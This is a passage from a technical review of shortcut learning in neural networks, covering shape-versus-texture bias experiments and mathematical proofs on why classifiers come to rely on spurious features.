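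Comparisons between networks are more informative. Earlier studies disagreed about whether networks with a stronger shape bias are more accurate on ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues reproduced both results with the cue-conflict test. The more accurate networks had a stronger texture bias among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, but a stronger shape bias among different architectures trained in the same way. On the new test, the more accurate networks had a stronger shape preference in both comparisons.

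### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues distinguish the cue a network follows when cues conflict from the cues it needs on ordinary pictures. A network may follow texture over shape in a conflict and still not need texture to recognise an object. Suppose a cat's fur adds 2 to the score for "cat", its outline adds 1.5, and a label must score at least 1 to be chosen. If elephant skin likewise adds 2 to the score for "elephant", the network will label a cat with elephant skin an elephant, but it will still recognise an ordinary cat after someone smooths away the fur.

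To measure dependence, they took 800 photographs from the same 16 categories and altered them in four ways. They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, or used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for a fifth of a second. They chose from a list of category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks retained.

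| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ConvMixer | 92% | 44% | 82% | 89% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
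| CLIP transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from the smoothing. The shuffle should have had little effect on a network that used only fine texture, since each piece is about 37 pixels wide and keeps its surface pattern. The modern recipe, with stronger augmentation, stronger regularisation and longer training, more than doubled the retained accuracy without changing the architecture. Some of this gain may be specific to the test, because some augmentations resemble the shuffling, as Burgert and colleagues note.

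The training recipe does not explain everything, since ConvMixer, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 depended strongly on local shape despite modern training. Size alone cannot be the reason, because ConvMixer has 21 million parameters and EfficientNet 30 million, compared with 26 million for the ResNet-50. Architecture may matter, but the researchers downloaded these networks already trained, so their recipes may also have differed.

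Burgert and colleagues next trained ResNet-50s with one standard recipe on photographs, medical images, and satellite and aerial images. Disrupting shape hurt performance most in the networks trained on photographs. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, although this varied between datasets, and those for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture. Since the architecture and recipe were the same, the differences must come from the pictures and the tasks. Depending on colour or texture is not necessarily a shortcut. Texture, for example, may be what defines farmland seen from above. Dependence also varied between classes within ImageNet. 88% of classes depended more on local shape than on texture, but zebras, corn and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

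### Replies from defenders of texture bias

A larger drop in accuracy may mean that the network depended more on the suppressed cue, or that the alteration destroyed more of the picture. In a direct reply to Burgert and colleagues, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the damage. They described every picture by a fixed set of measurements that did not come from any of the networks under test. They then computed J, the spread between the categories' averages divided by the spread within categories, and defined

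damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

Jiang and colleagues found that, at similar levels of damage, all five of their convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting shapes, which again suggests reliance on texture. But they also changed the alterations. They used a Gaussian blur, which removes more edge information than the filter in Burgert and colleagues' main experiment, and they warped the pictures instead of shuffling pieces. These choices may explain some of the reversal. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not isolate shape and texture perfectly and that the conclusion depends on the alterations used.

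Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that texture bias comes from architecture and that more data or augmentation will not remove it. Convolutional filters cover small areas, and pooling discards the exact positions that define a shape. The accompanying paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, adds that apparent shape bias usually reflects reliance on local fragments rather than on the arrangement of the whole object. Burgert and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because the standard ResNet-50 retained 83% of its accuracy when they cut the object into nine pieces and shuffled them.

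Kayyam's own experiment gives weaker support to the claim about architecture. Small networks learned to separate squares filled with stripes from circles filled with dots, so shape and texture both predicted every label. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks' answers followed texture. However, texture alone also worked better than shape alone for a fully connected network and a transformer, neither of which uses small convolutional filters, so convolution cannot be the only cause. The stripes and dots may have been easier to extract than the outlines in pictures 28 pixels wide.

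Changing other parts of a convolutional network can also reduce its texture bias. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Anilkumar Girija (2026) describes this bias as inherent in convolutional networks, but lowered it from 55% to 30% in a ResNet-50 by adding a branch that penalises texture features during training. The network kept its convolutional backbone, so convolution alone did not determine the level of bias.

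A ResNet-50's measured shape bias has ranged from about 20% to more than 80%, both when researchers changed its training and when they changed only the test pictures, so a single score cannot establish a property of the architecture. Researchers could compare ConvMixer and a ResNet-50 more fairly by training both with the same recipe on the same photographs. They could then test both on cue-conflict pictures with and without textured backgrounds, and on pictures with either shape or texture suppressed. If ConvMixer still depended more on local shape across these tests, the case for an architectural cause would be much stronger.

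## Mathematical proofs about why training prefers shortcuts

Proofs can show which assumptions are enough to make a learner rely on a shortcut, but only when the learner is simple enough to analyse. Most of the learners here are linear classifiers or networks with one hidden layer. The proof most relevant to the dispute comes from Puli and colleagues, who assume that the core feature always gives the right label. The shortcut is then redundant, and an optimal classifier would ignore it.

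### Margins and the maximum-margin solution

A linear classifier's output for an input x is w·x, where w is its list of weights. Its margin on an example with label y (+1 or −1) is y(w·x). The margin is positive if the answer is right, and its size measures how far the output is from changing sign.

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero. Once a classifier gets every training example right, doubling all its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss without changing any answer. The weights can therefore grow forever, but the proportions between them settle down. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent takes these proportions towards the maximum-margin solution:

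minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i(w·x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here ‖w‖² is the squared norm, the sum of the squared weights. Many sets of weights may give every example a margin of at least 1, and gradient descent tends towards the set with the smallest norm. The loss has no term that penalizes large weights, so this tendency is an inductive bias of the learner.

### A shortcut that beats a perfect core feature

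Puli and colleagues generated examples with equally common labels and inputs of d numbers:

x = (B·z, y, δ)

The shortcut z matches the label 90% of the time, and B sets its scale. The second number is the core feature, which equals the label. The remaining d − 2 numbers, δ, are random noise.

A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples with d = 300 and B = 10 classified all of them correctly. On test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. Its training loss was about one billionth, so training had not got stuck. A weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on everything else would have classified both sets perfectly.

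On the test data, accuracy was about 90% when the shortcut matched the label and about 30% when it did not. The noise follows a normal distribution, so the average margin was about 1.28 standard deviations above zero when the shortcut matched and 0.52 below zero when it did not. The core feature contributed half the sum of these two averages, 0.38, and the shortcut contributed half their difference, 0.90, so the shortcut moved the output more than twice as far.

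### Why the shortcut and some noise can need smaller weights

For a larger example, suppose k = 10 of the 1,000 training examples are counterexamples, with d = 10,000 and B = 10.

1. A weight of 1 on the core feature gives every example a margin of 1. The squared norm is 1.
2. The shortcut's values are 10 and −10, so a weight of only 0.1 on it gives the 990 matching examples a margin of 1. This adds 0.01 to the squared norm, but the counterexamples have a margin of −1.
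3. The classifier can memorise the counterexamples by their noise. Multiply each counterexample's noise by its label, add up the results, and use γ times the total as the noise weights. Each counterexample's margin rises by about γd, because its noise multiplied by itself is a sum of about d squares that average 1. The margin has to rise by 2, so γ = 2/d.
4. The other examples have unrelated noise, so the products largely cancel. Their margins typically change by γ√(kd), or 0.06.
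5. The noise weights have a squared norm of about γ²kd = 4k/d, or 0.004.

The total squared norm is about 0.014, or perhaps 0.02 after enlarging the weights slightly to cover the random changes in step 4. A classifier that relied mainly on the core feature could also use smaller weights by memorising noise, but the proof shows that its squared norm would still be at least about 0.07. The maximum-margin solution therefore relies more on the shortcut.

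In general, the shortcut and memorised noise need a squared norm of about 1/B² + 4k/d. This is small when the shortcut has large values, there are few counterexamples, and there is plenty of noise to memorise them by. The theorem turns this into four conditions:

- The number of examples, n, exceeds some fixed minimum.
- Fewer than a tenth of the examples are counterexamples.
- d is at least C₁·k·log(3n), for a constant C₁.
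- B is greater than C₂·√(d/k), for a constant C₂.

With probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the shortcut then moves the maximum-margin classifier's output more than the core feature does. The classifier's accuracy on new counterexamples is at most 50%.

A corollary extends the result to classifiers with fewer weights than training examples. This matters because other researchers had blamed shortcuts on models having more parameters than examples. However, the proof's constants are very large. C₁ is about 5.6 million, so for 1,000 examples with just under 100 counterexamples, the result would apply only with more than four billion inputs. The corollary would require more than 100 million examples to allow even one counterexample. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, and the example with 10,000 inputs suggests that these are too.

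The theorem therefore does not cover the experiment with 300 inputs. The argument about norms, as it stands, does not explain that experiment either, because with about 100 counterexamples, 4k/d is 1.33, which is more than the core feature requires on its own.

Learning speed may be the better explanation. If training starts from zero weights, the first step changes the shortcut's contribution to the output 80 times as much as the core feature's (B² × (0.9 − 0.1)). Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution very slowly, so the classifier may still have been far from it after 50,000 passes through the data. Both explanations depend on the shortcut's scale, but much longer training would help only if the problem is speed.

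### Uniform margins

A classifier that uses only the core feature has the same margin on every example. Puli and colleagues proved that, for their data, the converse holds when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples. If all the training margins are equal, the classifier must put all its weight on the core feature. Any weight on the shortcut would make the margins on counterexamples smaller than the others, and the noise would have to cancel that difference exactly on every example, which has probability zero. With more weights than examples, as in most image networks, exact cancellation becomes possible and the guarantee no longer holds.

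They then designed margin-control losses, which rise again once a margin becomes too large. The simplest adds a penalty on the squared output to cross-entropy:

loss = log(1 + exp(−m)) + λm²

Here m is the margin and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2. A second version penalises log(1 + m²) instead. A third follows cross-entropy up to a threshold and then mirrors it. A fourth multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows.

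These losses solved the artificial task. They also brought a network with one hidden layer to 100% accuracy on reversed test data, where standard training was still below 40% after 40,000 passes. The table gives worst-group accuracy on photographs, with training settings chosen either with or without group labels in the validation set.

| Loss | CelebA, with group labels | Waterbirds, with group labels | CelebA, without | Waterbirds, without |
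|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.8% | 70.8% | 57.5% | 69.1% |
| Squared-output penalty | 81.4% | 80.5% | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 77.9% |
| Mirrored cross-entropy | 81.1% | 75.9% | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| Damped margin | 79.4% | 78.6% | 70.8% | 74.8% |

Every margin-control loss beat cross-entropy in every column, and on a collection of online comments. Since the training pictures were the same, the loss function is a cause of the reliance on shortcuts. Each result averages only two runs, though, and the standard deviation for cross-entropy on CelebA was 9.4 points in the first column. The best result on Waterbirds is also well below the 90% or more that other researchers reached by retraining the last layer on balanced pictures. Large margins seem to account for part of the problem on real photographs, but not all of it.

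The results of standard training on CelebA also varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. In the best run, matching examples and counterexamples had similar losses, about 0.4. Puli and colleagues suggest that high learning rates and weight decay keep margins from growing. But Barsbey and colleagues traced the benefit of high learning rates partly to confident mistakes on counterexamples, which require large outputs. Nobody seems to have tested the two explanations against each other.

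### Scale and whitening

The shortcut in this example needs little weight because its values are large. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, put this in a general form. They describe the inputs by uncorrelated directions, each with its own variance λ_k. If v_k measures how much direction k contributes to the classifier's output, the squared norm is

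‖w‖² = Σ_k v_k²/λ_k

A direction with more variance therefore needs less weight to make the same contribution. In the example with B = 10, the shortcut has a variance of 100 and the core feature has a variance of 1. If we ignore the correlation between them, the shortcut can make the same contribution with a hundredth of the squared weight norm. An explicit penalty on the squared weights, known as a ridge penalty, has the same effect.

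Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the inputs so that every direction has a variance of 1. On whitened data, the maximum-margin solution minimises the sum of the squared margins while keeping each margin at 1 or more. This pushes the margins towards equality, which connects whitening to the uniform margins of Puli and colleagues.

Holstege and colleagues proved a formula for how much the core feature and the shortcut each influence the output on similar artificial data, when there are more noise inputs than examples and both numbers are large. If the shortcut matches the label 90% of the time and each feature has its own noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the core feature has about 46 times as much influence as the shortcut. This ratio doesn't depend on the shortcut's scale.

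They also tested whitening on real photographs by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 in the usual way, then fitting a new last layer to its features with and without whitening. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. The improvement on CelebA was also statistically significant. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words are the shortcut, whitening made no clear difference.

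Exact whitening loses no information, and a classifier with no preference for small weights could undo it. The Waterbirds result is therefore good evidence that this preference contributes to the effect in a real network's last layer. The original last layer also relied on the directions with the most variance, as the theory predicts. But whitening helps only when those directions carry the shortcut. It can also enlarge directions that contain little but noise, so the experiment used a corrected estimate of the variances.

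### Why the best test loss can include a spurious correlation

In classification with cross-entropy, the preference for small weights comes with the training procedure. In linear regression, researchers can turn it on and off, as Simone Bombari and Marco Mondelli did in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. Each of their inputs consists of two lists of numbers, a core part s and a shortcut part z. The label y is a weighted sum of the core part plus random noise, so z adds no information about y once s is known. The learner minimises the average squared error plus λ‖w‖², a penalty on the weights w.

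To measure how much spurious correlation a model f has learned, they keep the shortcut part of an example and replace its core part with one from an unrelated example, s̃:

C = Cov(f(s̃, z), y)

For a picture of a boat on a blue background, this means replacing the boat with an unrelated object and checking whether the output still correlates with the label "boat". If the model ignores the background, C is zero.

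Without a penalty, C is zero on average. Let w* be the true weights, which are zero for the whole shortcut part. With X as the table of training inputs and ε as the label noise, the least-squares solution is

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = w* + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

The second term averages out to zero because the label noise is unrelated to the inputs. If XᵀX is invertible, then, a correlation between s and z doesn't lead the model to use z, however strong the correlation is. Invertibility requires at least as many examples as inputs, and no input can be an exact linear combination of the others.

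A penalty changes this because sharing the work between correlated inputs allows smaller weights. The simplest case has one core number with a variance of 1 and one shortcut number with a variance of v. If c is their covariance, the formula of Bombari and Mondelli becomes

C = τc² / ((1 + τ)(v + τ) − c²)

Here τ is an effective penalty that grows with λ. The table gives C for a correlation of 0.9. For comparison, a model that made the best possible predictions from the shortcut alone would have a C of 0.81.

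| Effective penalty τ | C, shortcut variance 1 | C, shortcut variance 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

C first rises with the penalty and then falls, because a very strong penalty shrinks all the outputs. C is larger for the shortcut with more variance, even though the correlation is the same.

Bombari and Mondelli measure the simplicity of a shortcut made of many numbers by its largest variance along any one direction. The pixels of a blue sky change together from picture to picture, so most of their variance lies along a few directions. They proved an upper limit on C that rises with this largest variance and falls as the shortcut becomes less predictable from the core part. A higher upper limit doesn't prove that C itself is higher, but their experiments showed that C does rise with the variance. When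 they partly whitened the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs, which reduces the largest variance, the models learned less spurious correlation.

They also proved that C can be positive and still rising at the penalty with the lowest test loss. The proof assumes that there are many more examples than inputs, and that the core inputs are uncorrelated with one another and have a variance of 1. As the penalty increases from zero, the error due to label noise falls in proportion to τ, while the error from shrinking the true weights grows only with τ². A small penalty therefore lowers the test loss, and any small penalty also makes C positive.

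The test set here has the same correlation as the training set, so someone who tunes the penalty on ordinary held-out data will select a model that uses the shortcut, although the best possible predictor would ignore it. Without label noise, the best penalty would be zero. The trade-off therefore requires both label noise, which is a property of the data, and the penalty, which is part of the learner.

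Bombari and Mondelli extended the result to a random features model. This is a network with one very wide hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values, so that training changes only the output layer. They proved that it makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a larger penalty. Even when λ is zero, the equivalent penalty is

(number of inputs / number of examples) × (strength of the activation's nonlinear part / strength of its linear part)

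With 800 inputs, 2,000 examples and the tanh activation, this comes to about 0.05, and the model learned a clear spurious correlation without any explicit penalty. With a nearly linear activation, the figure was about 0.005 and C stayed close to zero. Only the activation differed, so the architecture alone caused the difference in this case. The formula also implies that more data would weaken the effect.

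### Availability in linear and ReLU networks

Hermann and colleagues proved a related result about availability, alongside their experiments on artificial data. They used the fact that a very wide network trains approximately like a kernel method, which makes predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Its predictions combine a few basic functions, called the eigenfunctions of the kernel.

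The scale of feature i, a_i, sets its availability, and its average size, μ_i, sets its predictivity. Hermann and colleagues multiplied the scale of one feature by a factor close to 1 and measured how much the shape of the network's output changed. They say a network has an availability bias if it is more sensitive to the scale of the more available feature.

A linear network has only one eigenfunction. Changing a feature's scale makes the whole output larger or smaller but leaves its shape the same, so the sensitivity is zero for both features. With ReLU activations there are two eigenfunctions, and changing a scale alters the mixture. The difference in sensitivity between features 1 and 2 then has the same sign as

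a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

A ReLU network is therefore more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of scale and average size. In the experiments, the shortcut is right 85% of the time and the core feature 90%, so the shortcut has the larger product once its scale is about 24% greater than the core feature's.

The proof relies on several approximations. It treats the variation within each class as very small, replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic formula, and holds the eigenfunctions fixed while the scale changes. The bias between the features also first appears in the ninth derivative of the output's shape. The theorem thus gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, for which the experiments are better evidence.

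### The apparent conflict over linear models

Puli and colleagues proved that a linear model can rely more on a shortcut than on a core feature that predicts the label perfectly. Hermann and colleagues found linear models relatively unbiased and proved that they have no availability bias. Both can be right because the two groups studied different losses and data and defined "bias" differently.

| | Puli and colleagues | Bombari and Mondelli | Hermann and colleagues, experiments |
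|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error, with or without a penalty | Squared error |
| Core feature | Always gives the label | Gives the label apart from noise | Right 90% of the time |
| Noise inputs to memorise | Hundreds or more | None set aside as noise | None |
| Measure of bias | Shortcut moves the output more than the core feature | Covariance C | Reliance beyond that of the optimal classifier |
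| Linear model | Can be biased | Biased only with a penalty | Little bias |

The loss matters most. When the classes overlap and there is no penalty, squared error has a single best solution, whose predictions don't depend on how large the shortcut is. This explains why linear models did well in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, and it agrees with the zero that Bombari and Mondelli found without a penalty. In the data of Puli and colleagues, many sets of weights classify every training example correctly. Training then favors small weights, so the scale of each feature affects which set it finds.

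Noise inputs let a classifier memorise the counterexamples. Without noise inputs, the maximum-margin classifier in Puli and colleagues' example would have to use the core feature, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer on every counterexample. Hermann and colleagues' inputs combined only two underlying values, so they contained nothing else to memorise.

A linear model with "no availability bias", as Hermann and colleagues define it, can still favour a large shortcut. In their linear theorem, the one eigenfunction gives feature i a weight proportional to a_i²μ_i, where a_i is the feature's scale and μ_i reflects how predictive it is. If two features are equally predictive and the shortcut is ten times larger, the shortcut gets 100 times the weight. Most people would call that a bias towards the available feature. Their definition doesn't count it as one because, under the proof's approximations,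 changing the scale further would not change the shape of the output.

### The order in which a network learns

Training reaches the maximum-margin solution only after unlimited time, but real training stops much earlier. Other theories therefore describe which feature a network learns first and how the gradient changes afterwards.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* summarises the idea of gradient starvation. A network uses the shortcut to fit most of the examples confidently. The loss on those examples then flattens, leaving little gradient for learning the core feature, and the network memorises the counterexamples. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2021) gave a mathematical version of this idea and proposed the penalty on squared outputs as a remedy.

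Puli and colleagues showed that the assumptions behind that theory fail for their own data. The theory requires any two training examples to be nearly unrelated, so that the product of their inputs is close to zero. In their data, the product is 101 plus a random amount when two examples share a label and a shortcut value. The penalty still works on these data, which they attribute to more uniform margins. So the penalty can succeed where the theory does not apply, but starvation may still occur in other networks.

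*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan et al., 2021) distinguishes two ways a model can learn a shortcut even when the data has a perfect core feature. Under a geometric skew, using the shortcut and fitting the few counterexamples takes smaller weights than fitting every example without the shortcut, so the maximum-margin solution uses the shortcut. Under a statistical skew, gradient descent keeps some weight on the shortcut for a very long time, even if the maximum-margin solution ignores it. The experiment with 300 inputs may be an example of statistical skew. Puli and colleagues add that putting some weight on a shortcut isn't always harmful, and give an example where such a classifier still gets every counterexample right.

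LaBonte and Muthukumar proved a result in 2026 about the order of learning in a nonlinear network. Their inputs are lists of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 when the first two entries differ, which is an exclusive-or rule. The third entry is the shortcut and matches the label in all but a share λ of examples. They analysed a ReLU network with one hidden layer that sees new examples at every step, so it never has a fixed training set to memorise. Training goes through three stages:

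1. The hidden units start with tiny random weights. Very soon, each unit's weight on the shortcut has the same sign as the unit's effect on the output.
2. From then on the two weights reinforce each other, and the shortcut's influence grows exponentially. The weights for the exclusive-or rule can also grow exponentially, but they get a much smaller initial push, by a factor of about √d.
3. The examples that match the shortcut now have large margins and contribute little gradient. The exclusive-or rule almost stops growing.

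The theorem applies when counterexamples become rare quickly enough as d increases. It covers training long enough to learn the exclusive-or rule if there were no shortcut. By the end of that training, accuracy approaches 100% on matching examples and 0% on counterexamples. The learner can therefore acquire the effect without memorising any noise, because it learns one feature much faster than the other.

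When counterexamples to the shortcut make up a fixed share of the data, the evidence comes from simulations and a simplified calculation for one hidden unit. When the share was large enough, some units in a simulated network learned the exclusive-or rule after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut. If real networks divide their features this way, that would help explain why retraining the last layer works.

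The simplified calculation also gives the time until the core feature overtakes the shortcut. If the initial core weight is 0.01, reducing the counterexamples from 10% to 1% multiplies this time by nearly five, and reducing them to 0.1% multiplies it by about 32. The same network, trained for the same time, could therefore learn the core feature from one dataset and miss it in another.

### Which quantities belong to the data and which to the learner

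Every one of these results depends on properties of both the data and the learner.

| Result | Data | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin (Puli and colleagues) | Number of counterexamples, number of noise inputs, scale of the shortcut | Cross-entropy with gradient descent |
| Regression (Bombari and Mondelli) | Correlation, variance of the shortcut, label noise, number of examples | Penalty, activation function |
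| Kernels (Hermann and colleagues) | Predictivity and scale of each feature | Linear or ReLU activation |
| Exclusive-or (LaBonte and Muthukumar) | Share of counterexamples, complexity of each rule | ReLU units, gradient descent, size of the starting weights |

The regression formula shows the dependence most directly. For one core number and one shortcut number, the numerator of C is τc², the learner's effective penalty times the squared covariance in the data. If either the penalty or the covariance is zero, the spurious correlation disappears.

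Scale is harder to attribute to either the data or the model. It is a property of the inputs, and whitening can change it without changing the learner. But it affects the result only if the learner is sensitive to the size of its weights, which unpenalised least squares is not.

The scale of the shortcut feature also determines whether the shortcut solution has the smaller weights. Truong and Truong assume in their main definition that shortcut solutions have the larger norm, whereas in the example of Puli and colleagues the shortcut solution has the smaller one. If B were 0.1 instead of 10 in that example, the shortcut would need a weight of 10 to give the matching examples a margin of 1, for a squared norm of 100. The core feature would still need a weight of only 1. The maximum-margin solution would then rely mainly on the core feature, even though the shortcut still matched the label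 90% of the time and the learner had not changed.
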